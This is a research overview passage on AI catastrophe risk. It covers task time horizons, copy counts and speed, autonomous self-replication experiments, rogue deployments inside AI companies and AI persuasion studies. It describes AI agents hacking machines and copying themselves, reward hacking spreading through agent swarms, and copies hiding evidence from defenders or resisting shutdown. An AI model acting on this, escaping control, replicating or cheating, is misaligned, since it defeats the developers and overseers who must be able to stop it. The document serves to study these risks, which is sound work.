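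METR's November update included some work of this second kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on hard-to-score tasks, so this is a lag rather than a fixed limit. The count of useful designs also doesn't show how close the best one came. But choosing what to test and recognising a bad argument without an answer key are closer than fixing code to the decisions that someone running a long secret project would face.

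Ordinary office work falls in between. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegate to them. The agents did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models. If 46% is typical for tasks of that length, the 50% horizon on this work is around two to four hours, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure.

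Missing context probably explains some of the gap. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks suit a skilled newcomer who has only the instructions. A research team's requests, by contrast, often depend on things that everyone in the office knows. Precise instructions help a great deal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents carrying out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, with people directing them, choosing the priorities and judging the results. Cotra points to agents that worked from very exact specifications to write a C compiler (a program that turns C code into machine instructions) or move a large game to a new platform, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

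In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) concludes from the company data that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly wrong. At an 80% success rate, he puts the extrapolated horizons at 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. These multiples overstate the gap, because Naam compares real use with horizons inferred from a general benchmark score, not with METR's direct measurements. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to requests that no one could fulfil. If a quarter of requests are impossible or too vague, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. The tenfold gap at a 50% success rate is less affected by this problem and is still large.

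Opponents make a task harder, and neither METR's tasks nor most office work includes them. Ord notes that METR's original suite involved no interaction with other agents. A group preparing an attack, or an AI system hiding from its developer, may face investigators who search for it, change their defences and set traps. Its chance of failure then depends on what the investigators do and how many days pass, as well as on the amount of work. A plan that takes only a few hours of work might last a year if someone has to wait for a delivery or an opportunity. The planner must act on guesses about what others know, and usually can't repeat the attempt eight times from the same starting point.

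The planning horizon could be defined as how far ahead an agent must plan under these conditions. Progress on long software tasks is some evidence about it, since both kinds of work require an agent to keep track of a goal and notice mistakes. But nobody has shown how to convert a time horizon on software tasks into a planning horizon, and an agent with a 27-hour time horizon might still be poor at strategy over a few hours.

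### Which routes to catastrophe need a long horizon

People can make up for much of an AI system's short horizon if they can divide a project and check the pieces. Assuming Ord's constant failure rate, an agent with a 27-hour horizon has a 0.1% chance of finishing a 270-hour project alone. If someone divides the project into 100 pieces of 2.7 hours, the agent has a 93% chance of completing each piece, but its chance of completing all of them is still 0.1%. If that person also checks every piece and has the agent redo each failed one once, the chance of finishing the project rises to about 64%. With up to two repeats for each piece, it is about 97%.

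The calculation assumes that the checker recognises failures and that each attempt is independent of earlier ones. METR's data cast doubt on the second assumption. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that in 83% of cases a model either succeeded or failed at every run of a task, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. An agent that fails a piece will therefore often fail it again. The project would stall there until a person did the piece or found another way, so the people involved need skill at the steps the AI can't do.

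Cotra suggests that AI systems might eventually divide large projects into smaller tasks themselves. Few projects are one indivisible year-long task, and most software that takes many people months may consist of jobs that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning work and all of them keeping careful records. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

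Deliberate misuse needs the shortest task horizons, because a criminal group or a state can make the overall plan, give the AI system one piece at a time and judge the results. Computer attacks suit this approach especially well, because attackers can often see at once whether a piece of code works. Laboratory work on a weapon gives slower and more ambiguous results, so it depends more on people's own judgement. A longer horizon still makes misuse more dangerous, since it reduces the number of skilled people a group has to recruit, trust and keep quiet.

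Societies could also hand over control to AI systems gradually, without any system completing a long task. A bank or a ministry might delegate thousands of small decisions, each taking minutes, and stop checking them once errors became rare. A success rate of 99% or 99.9% on short tasks probably matters more here than the 50% horizon, the length of task a system can finish half the time.

An AI system that tries to take power against everyone's wishes would have the most demanding task. No person would divide the work for it or correct its mistakes. It, or a team of its copies, would have to carry out a plan over a long period, judge progress without clear feedback and stay ahead of people trying to stop it. Existing evidence that AI systems can finish long tasks is weakest under these conditions.

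An AI system might not need a long time horizon to commit sabotage inside an AI company. If its developer already trusts it to edit training code or run safety tests, a single harmful change might take less than an hour of skilled work. Escaping notice afterwards could be harder than making the change, depending on how closely people check the system's work.

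## The number of copies and the speed at which they run

A time horizon describes what one AI agent can do alone. But a developer can run many copies of a trained model, and each may work much faster than a person. The copy count is how many copies can run at once on the available computing power. Serial speed is how fast one copy completes steps that must happen in order.

### Estimating the copy count

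The basic calculation is a division:

copies = total computing throughput / throughput that one instance uses

Analysts usually estimate how many agents can run by multiplying the number of chips by the number of agents each chip can run. Li and Bye (2026) do this in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. They count an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

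The number of agents per chip comes from a test that replays recorded sessions of agents fixing problems in public code. The testers keep adding agents until the system can no longer serve them at a set speed, according to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents on each of its GB300 chips and 1.4 on the older H200. Each agent writes about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

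These figures allow a rough estimate of how many agents OpenAI could run. Epoch AI puts the company's computing power at the end of 2025 at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an older NVIDIA chip. Suppose that all of it ran agents, with nothing left for training or customers, and that the agents' work resembled the test sessions. If the fleet consisted of GB300s, and assuming each does as much arithmetic as 2.5 H100s, it would have 680,000 chips and could run about 39 million agents (680,000 × 57.5). If it consisted of H200s, which do arithmetic at the same rate as H100s, it could run only about 2.4 million (1.7 million × 1.4).

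The two results differ by a factor of 16 although the amount of arithmetic is the same. Running a model also depends on memory and on the links between chips, so *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) includes both in a new index. Better software also explains part of the gap, since NVIDIA tuned the GB300 setup itself and Artificial Analysis built the H200 setup. OpenAI's real fleet was probably a mixture of chips. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 and the closely related GB200 made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the time.

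Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory manufacturers ship through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million leading-model agents, while Li and Bye's central estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 1.9 billion. Each leading-model agent would therefore use roughly 11 to 58 times as much hardware as a DeepSeek V4 Pro agent. The table applies that ratio to OpenAI's fleet.

| If the whole fleet consisted of | Agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro | Agents running a leading model |
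|---|---|---|
| GB300 chips | 39 million | 0.7 to 3.5 million |
| H200 chips | 2.4 million | 40,000 to 210,000 |

If only a tenth of the fleet were free, every number would fall by a factor of ten. But OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and another such year would multiply every number by four. The number of copies is a simple ratio, but nobody outside the companies can yet estimate it to within a factor of a hundred. In October 2025, Epoch AI used a different method and estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

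Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. This is possible because training a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy. Karnofsky argued that that many copies could overpower humanity even if none were cleverer than a person.

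A single developer could run far fewer than Karnofsky's several hundred million copies of a leading 2026 model. Epoch AI's range of 33 to 171 million copies assumes the use of all the world's chips, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. A developer could reach Karnofsky's number with models that need less computing power, but those copies would be less capable.

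### How fast capacity is growing

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, largely because newer chips are better suited to running agents. If the capacity to run agents kept growing at that rate, the number of agents the world could run would double about every five and a half months, but Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

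For a group with a fixed budget, the price of running AI matters more than how many chips exist worldwide. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the same holds for agents, a criminal group that could afford ten agents at a given level of ability one year could afford 130 the next. An AI system that copied itself without permission would have only the computing power it could buy or steal, rather than the amount a developer has.

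An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a normal working week. Li and Bye therefore compare their leading-model agents to 140 to 700 million full-time employees, while the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The comparison is based only on hours and doesn't measure how much useful work the agents do.

### Why speed and numbers are not interchangeable

An operator with a fixed set of chips has to choose between running more agents and running them faster. A chip processes many agents' requests together, so adding agents raises total output but slows each agent. Artificial Analysis therefore measures capacity at several speeds, which it lists as 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second for DeepSeek V4 Pro (NVIDIA lists 30, 100 and 300).

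Whether the extra agents are worth the lost speed depends on the work. A simple model is

output = s × N^a

where s is the speed of each agent, N is the number of agents and a describes how well the work divides. If a is 1, doubling the number of agents is as good as doubling their speed. If a is 0.5, doubling the output takes either twice the speed or four times as many agents, and a tenfold increase takes ten times the speed or 100 times as many. An operator who quadruples the number of agents then gains only if each keeps more than half its speed.

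The value of a makes a large difference when there are many copies. The *Compute Forecast* from the 2025 scenario AI 2027 predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. If a is 1, those copies would do the work of 50 million people thinking at normal speed. If a is 0.5, they would do the work of one person thinking 50,000 times as fast as normal. A team of ordinary people would need 2.5 billion members to match that, because large human teams are also inefficient when a is 0.5.

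The forecast equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which puts human speed at ten words a second. By that measure, an agent writing 30 tokens (about 22 words) a second thinks at about twice human speed, and one writing 300 tokens a second thinks at about 22 times human speed. This measure is crude, since an agent may use many more words than a person to reach the same conclusion.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why research is hard to divide among many researchers. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that make the same discovery produce little more than one team would have. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the problem into different parts, keep the researchers informed of one another's results and fit the parts together.

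Trammell also argues that a fixed value of a overestimates progress when N is very large, because it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. A project can use only so many workers at any given time, and better coordination tools raise that limit. The limit may start much higher for AI agents than for people, because new instances can begin with everything that an existing one knows about a project, and they can share code and records of experiments without years of training. But Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied where the limit is. They could test this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for the same length of time.

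For harmful plans, a probably varies just as widely. Copies can divide the work almost perfectly when they are searching thousands of unrelated programs for flaws or writing to millions of different people. They can hardly divide the work of making a single plan in which each decision depends on the one before, so a million extra copies might add little to what one good copy could do.

### Steps that computing cannot hurry

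Faster agents also run into a limit, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl described in 1967. If a fraction f of a job can go k times faster and the rest can't, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If one part of a job takes 90% of the time, making that part 50 times faster makes the whole job about 8.5 times faster, and making it infinitely fast makes the whole job only 10 times faster.

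Suppose a project would take one agent 100 days at human speed: 10 days waiting for deliveries and replies, 30 days on reasoning that must happen in order, and 60 days on work that can be split perfectly among copies. A thousand copies at human speed would finish in about 40 days, because adding copies shortens only the work that can be split. One copy at 50 times human speed would finish in 11.8 days. A thousand copies at that speed would need 10.6 days, and adding more copies or speed could save less than one more day.

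The longer a plan has to wait for events outside the computer, the less an AI system gains from running faster. Cells take time to grow, parcels spend days in transit, and an official who has to approve a payment may not read the request until Monday. Copies can sometimes shorten the wait by running experiments in parallel or by preparing a response to every likely reply, but parallel experiments need more laboratory space and materials as well as more computing power. A plan carried out entirely on computers has far fewer of these delays than one that requires making a weapon.

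Speed also helps when someone is trying to stop the plan. If defenders take a day to notice a break-in, an agent working at 50 times human speed has had 50 days of thinking time, which it might use to hide evidence of the intrusion or exploit a flaw before anyone patches it. This advantage disappears if the defenders use equally fast AI and don't have to wait for a person's approval.

### Comparing a system with a team of experts

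Instead of counting copies, one can ask what team of people the whole system could outperform. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo called a system a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time t to do the task. He extended this to teams by considering whether the system beats n experts working together for time t.

When n is 1, this resembles METR's time horizon, although METR measures success at a particular set of tasks, while Ngo compares the system with experts across most kinds of thinking. Larger values of n are closer to how people assess threats. Security agencies already ask whether a project would take three specialists a month or a thousand people several years. A system that beats the larger team could replace a workforce that only a state can recruit.

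The two numbers, n and t, cannot be combined into a single total of working hours, because human teams also divide work imperfectly. A hundred people working for a day may make less progress on a difficult proof than one person working for 100 days, but they may search more of a forest. Whether a model outperforms a team also depends on the computing budget. The model might lose to ten experts when it runs as one instance and beat them when it runs as a million, so any claim about n and t needs to include the number of copies and their speed.

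The main obstacle to using the measure is the amount of skilled labour it requires. A single comparison with ten experts working for a month takes about 1,600 hours, and an evaluator would need many such comparisons on different tasks. The measure is therefore more useful for defining what people are worried about than for testing each new model.

### What large teams of agents have done

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new system of enzymes resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one person works in ten years of full-time work. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes did.

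Credit for the discovery is disputed. CNN (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them. If people did choose where to look, the agents did the searching but did not direct it. Either way, searching databases is among the easiest kinds of work to divide among agents.

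A large programming project provides clearer evidence of speed. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude agents. The agents had the old version of the program as a complete guide, as in the exactly specified projects that Cotra pointed to.

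Neither case shows how much the number of agents mattered, since nobody repeated the work with a tenth as many. Controlled studies are better for this. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an older model up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software problems. The share of problems it solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, an increase of about 3.5 times. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 15.9% chance of success, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Extra attempts also help only when something, such as an automatic test, can pick out the correct one.

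A team of cooperating agents may do better or worse than a single agent. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 configurations, giving each the same tools and the same total limit on the text it could process. On financial analysis, which splits into separate questions, teams with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Messages between teammates counted towards the text limit, which left less for working on the problem. An operator with spare chips would face less of this trade-off, and newer models may coordinate better, but the contrast between the two kinds of task is what the model with the exponent a would predict.

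### Copies that share mistakes

People on a team catch some of one another's errors because they have different training and habits. Copies of one model have the same weights, and Trammell calls the resulting lack of variety a severe limitation. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones by training the copies differently.

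Statisticians have a formula for how much shared error costs. If N advisers make errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging their judgements is only as accurate as averaging those of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent advisers. With a correlation of just 0.1, ten copies are worth about five independent advisers, a thousand are worth 9.9, and no number is ever worth more than ten. Shared blind spots also make copies poor checkers of one another's work.

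Agents can also influence one another while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating to get credit for a task instead of doing it as intended. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

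The experiments show that testing a single agent can badly underestimate misbehavior in a group of the same agents. A propensity that looks negligible when an agent is tested alone may spread through a group once one member acts on it. The misbehavior in these experiments was cheating on a task, which is far from planning a catastrophe, and the results do not show that agents would join one another in serious sabotage.

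Shared behaviour can make the worst outcome larger even when the average stays the same. Suppose a company runs a million copies, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning against it. If the chances are independent, about 1,000 copies will turn, leaving 999,000 that could help catch them. If one shared flaw determines what all of them do, there is a 99.9% chance that none turn and a 0.1% chance that all million turn at once, including any assigned to watch the rest.

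## Autonomous replication and the resources it needs

Autonomous replication is an AI system's ability to obtain resources, run more copies of itself and keep them running without human help. A developer controls how many copies of a model run on its own computers, and autonomous replication would weaken that control. If copies were running in places nobody knew about, people could no longer stop them all by switching off one data centre.

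*RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) designed in 2025, divides autonomous replication into four parts. A system would have to obtain its own weights, obtain money or computing power, install and start copies on new machines, and keep those copies running while people try to regain control. An open-weight model would not have to steal its weights from its developer, because anyone can download them.

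### Tests of the separate parts

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt by METR, then called ARC Evals, to measure this ability. The researchers built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude models and gave them 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files, and one of the hardest was to trick a student into revealing a university login. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one attempt at the login task, which took more than a hundred actions, the agent researched someone else with the target's name. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate on their own, but that they could not rule it out for the next generation of models based on these tests.

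Their definition also included adaptation, which means noticing that a strategy has failed and trying another. The definition did not require a system to steal its own weights, because someone else might already have leaked or stolen them.

RepliBench covers more of the ability to replicate autonomously, with 86 tasks in 20 families. AISI ran it on seven leading models of the time. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when AISI counted only the hardest versions of the tasks. The scoring was lenient because a model passed a task if any of ten attempts worked. If attempts are independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each would score just over 50%.

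The models were good at renting computing power and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They were worse at setting up copies that would keep running, and none could pass the identity checks that banks use. AISI expected later models to do much better on these checks because image generators had improved since the tests.

A model that fails some of these tasks probably can't replicate on its own. Passing them all may still not be enough, because every step has to work in the same attempt. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) tested whether copies persist as well as whether they start, and found significant obstacles to lasting replication, including models' difficulty retaining context.

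Scores on the separate parts of replication have risen quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that success rates on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The 60% was measured on simplified tasks in controlled settings, so it is not the chance that a model would succeed in the outside world.

### Experiments that copy a whole model

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the copying step from start to finish. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, they told 32 AI systems to create a separate, working copy of themselves, without explaining how. Each system had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), small enough to run on a personal computer, to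 70% for one with 123 billion.

The Fudan group defined replication as making a copy on a device that the system can already access. The systems did not have to earn money, break into anything or hide from anyone, so the experiment tested one of AISI's four parts and left out most of what makes the other three hard. This narrow definition may explain why the result seemed to contradict OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested stronger models and reported little risk of replication.

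*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Palisade Research, which studies risky AI behaviour. Palisade put an agent on one computer and a deliberately vulnerable website on another. The agent first had to gain control of the second computer, then copy a model and its software there, start the model and check that it answered.

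Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models improved from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rate to 73% for Opus 4.6 and 15% for GPT-5.4. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and instead copied those of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5, so the results measure skill at installing a model on a hacked machine and do not show that Claude or GPT could escape from its developer.

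Open-weight models have copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre chip, did so in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, after receiving one instruction on a computer in Canada, it copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy spread to Finland, and the next to India, all within two hours and 41 minutes and without human help.

Each target had one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, points out that a full language model is much harder to move than an ordinary computer worm (a program that copies itself between machines). The Qwen3.5 files came to about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding reachable,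 vulnerable servers with suitable chips.

Smaller models could use a much wider range of machines. In an October Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether models could spread across cheap household devices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, and that it ran slowly. In another experiment, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but couldn't combine them. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

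The same article quotes Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, calling the experiment "engineered to succeed". The test software launched the programs and told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. This is a good reason not to assume the same thing would happen on real networks. It casts less doubt on the finding about hardware, because the television boxes were real and the model did run on them.

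### When the number of copies grows

Copying successfully once has little consequence if copies disappear faster than new ones start. What matters is net growth. For copies that pay for their own computing power, a simple version is

daily growth = (earnings − running cost) / starting cost − share shut down

where earnings and running cost are per copy per day.

In an invented example, each copy earns $30 a day, costs $20 a day to run and needs $100 to start. The remaining $10 a day pays for a tenth of a new copy, so the population grows by 10% a day before any shutdowns. If defenders shut down 5% of the copies each day, the population still grows by 5% a day and doubles in about 14 days. If they shut down 12%, it shrinks by 2% a day. The table shows the effect of small changes in the other numbers.

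| Each copy's finances | Growth before shutdowns | With 5% shut down each day | With 12% shut down each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $30, costs $20 to run, $100 to start | 10% a day | Doubles in 14 days | Halves in 34 days |
| Earnings fall to $24 | 4% a day | Halves in 69 days | Halves in 8 days |
| Running cost falls to $10 | 20% a day | Doubles in 5 days | Doubles in 9 days |

If each copy earned one-fifth less, the population would shrink instead of grow, because running costs take up most of what a copy earns. For the same reason, cheaper computing power could make a shrinking population grow without any improvement in the model. Defenders can stop the growth without finding every copy, but they have to find them all to end the population, and if the weights are public, someone could start a new one the next day.

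A shrinking population can still do damage. At a loss of 2% a day, about 160 of 1,000 copies would remain after three months. A growing population can also die out by chance while it is small. If new copies and shutdowns occur at random at the example's rates of 10% and 5% a day, a population that starts with one copy dies out half the time, and one that starts with ten dies out about one time in a thousand.

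Nobody knows the real numbers. Air and colleagues put the rental price of a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day, although several copies could share one chip. The tests described above measure whether a model can complete particular steps, not how much a copy would earn in a day or how fast defenders would shut copies down.

Competition would probably reduce what a rogue AI could earn. Companies already sell the work of AI agents, and as more of them do so, prices should fall towards the cost of the computing power the agents use. A rogue copy doing honest freelance work would then have almost no money left for new copies. Crime might pay better, but it would also lead to more shutdowns.

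Copies that take over other people's machines don't need to earn money. Their growth rate is the number of machines each copy captures per day, minus the share of captured machines that defenders clean up per day. The supply of weakly defended machines is likely to limit this growth more than the agent's reliability does. In Palisade's tests, when agents had to launch the next attack themselves, about 6% of runs produced a working copy. At that rate, a copy that could try once an hour would capture about 1.4 machines a day (24 × 0.06) if it never ran out of targets as weak as Palisade's.

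Zhou and Freeman expect an AI population on household devices to double within days. If it doubles every three days, defenders would have to clean up roughly another quarter of the infected devices every day to stop the growth. Many owners never update these devices or check what is running on them.

The copies might also improve as they spread. In Anthropic's tests, small models left notes for later copies, and Nolan reports that success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Hintze (2026) found in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that small language models can also evolve as organisms do, through small changes to what is copied, but that selection lowers their mutation rate. Unlike an organism, a model can lower its rate to zero, which may limit how far it evolves.

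### A threat in itself, or a convenient benchmark?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether replication is dangerous in itself. Skeptics say evaluators chose it mainly as a benchmark for whether a system can act effectively on its own over a long period, which is hard to test directly. Earning money and starting a copy are concrete tasks that require similar skills. On this view, people later mistook the benchmark for a prediction of how a catastrophe would happen.

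In their 2023 study, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues proposed replication as something to measure and forecast, and as a point after which limiting what a system could do becomes much harder. They also described direct harms. Thousands or millions of copies could run for years, improve themselves, work on weapons, or commit ordinary crimes such as blackmail on a very large scale.

The case for treating replication as a threat depends mostly on how hard it would be to reverse. There would be no central switch to turn off the copies, and the owners of infected machines might not know about them. METR studied this scenario in 2024 and, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of such agents. Rogue copies that kept improving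 could also undermine an international agreement to slow AI development, since they would not be party to it.

Sceptics reply that a rogue population would be poorly placed to gain power. It would have to stay hidden, replace its losses, and compete with AI companies that have far more computing power and keep producing better models. It would also be easier to notice as it grew. At $20 a day each, a million copies would cost $7.3 billion a year, and it is hard to spend that much without attracting attention from banks and police. Companies and governments are also giving millions of other AI agents legitimate access to important systems. If those agents are misaligned, they could do more harm through that access than a rogue population could.

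Developers and evaluators have moved towards the sceptics' position. METR gave a specific replication threshold lower priority than tests of adaptation and general autonomy. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy once required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate, but by 2026 no longer listed replication among its thresholds. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so this capability no longer delays a model's release.

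Replication has become a worse benchmark for general autonomy since 2023. Installing a model on a new machine is now a fairly routine computing task, and a small open-weight model can do it a third of the time on an easy target. Success at this task is weak evidence that the same model could run a profitable fraud for a year while investigators looked for it. Time horizons measure autonomy more directly.

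Replication is more dangerous the more each copy can do. A large population of weak models might be a lasting nuisance, sending spam and stealing money, but this would fall well short of a catastrophe. If a system could already outwit investigators or help make weapons, replication would remove the most obvious remedy, which is to turn it off. The sceptics are probably right that such a system could also do great harm without leaving its developer's computers, but a developer that discovers the problem can still cut off those computers.

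If no one tells a system to spread, the danger also depends on whether it would try to replicate. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes a test in which agents managed services on a cluster of servers, with jobs such as balancing the workload. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models attempted to replicate under pressure. Starting another copy can be an ordinary way to do such jobs, so the result is poor evidence that the models were trying to escape. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

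### Unauthorised copies inside AI companies

An AI system could escape supervision without leaving its developer's computers. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a group of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Inside an AI company, the agents already have access to powerful computers that the company pays for, and the model weights are often stored nearby. Such a deployment could therefore avoid much of what makes replication difficult elsewhere, but it would have to stay hidden from the people with the best chance of detecting it.

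METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents starting a rogue deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR considered whether the agents had the means and motive to start a rogue deployment, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity.

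METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one highly robust, meaning able to survive serious efforts to find it and shut it down. In terms of AISI's four parts, METR thought the agents could plausibly start copies but not keep them running against determined opposition.

The companies had some influence over what the public learned. They could withdraw from the exercise without METR disclosing it, and they could remove private information from the published report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that had little bearing on its main assessment. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

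METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. Its more reassuring finding therefore applies only to the models these companies had in February and March 2026.

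## Persuasion and manipulation

An AI system that lacks money, a laboratory or permission to run a program might get them from people. It could also try to change the opinions of a whole population. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any attempt to change what people believe or do, and manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's judgement, for example by inventing a deadline or playing on guilt.

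A simple model of influence over a population multiplies four quantities:

influence = people reached × effect per exchange × share of the effect that lasts × share of changed opinions that lead to action

Most experiments measure the effect per exchange, usually a single conversation.

### What one conversation does to opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. On average, the models moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The table shows how much different changes added to this effect.

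| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in a model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Different later training (two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size) | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

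Model size mattered less than many people had feared, and small models can be strong persuaders. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough for a laptop, had a persuasive effect of about 6 points. Picking the best of its possible replies raised this to about 9 points, level with the older version of GPT-4o. A group with modest computers could copy this method, but it would need a good judge of replies. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations.

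Models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the least accurate claims. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

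### AI against paid persuaders

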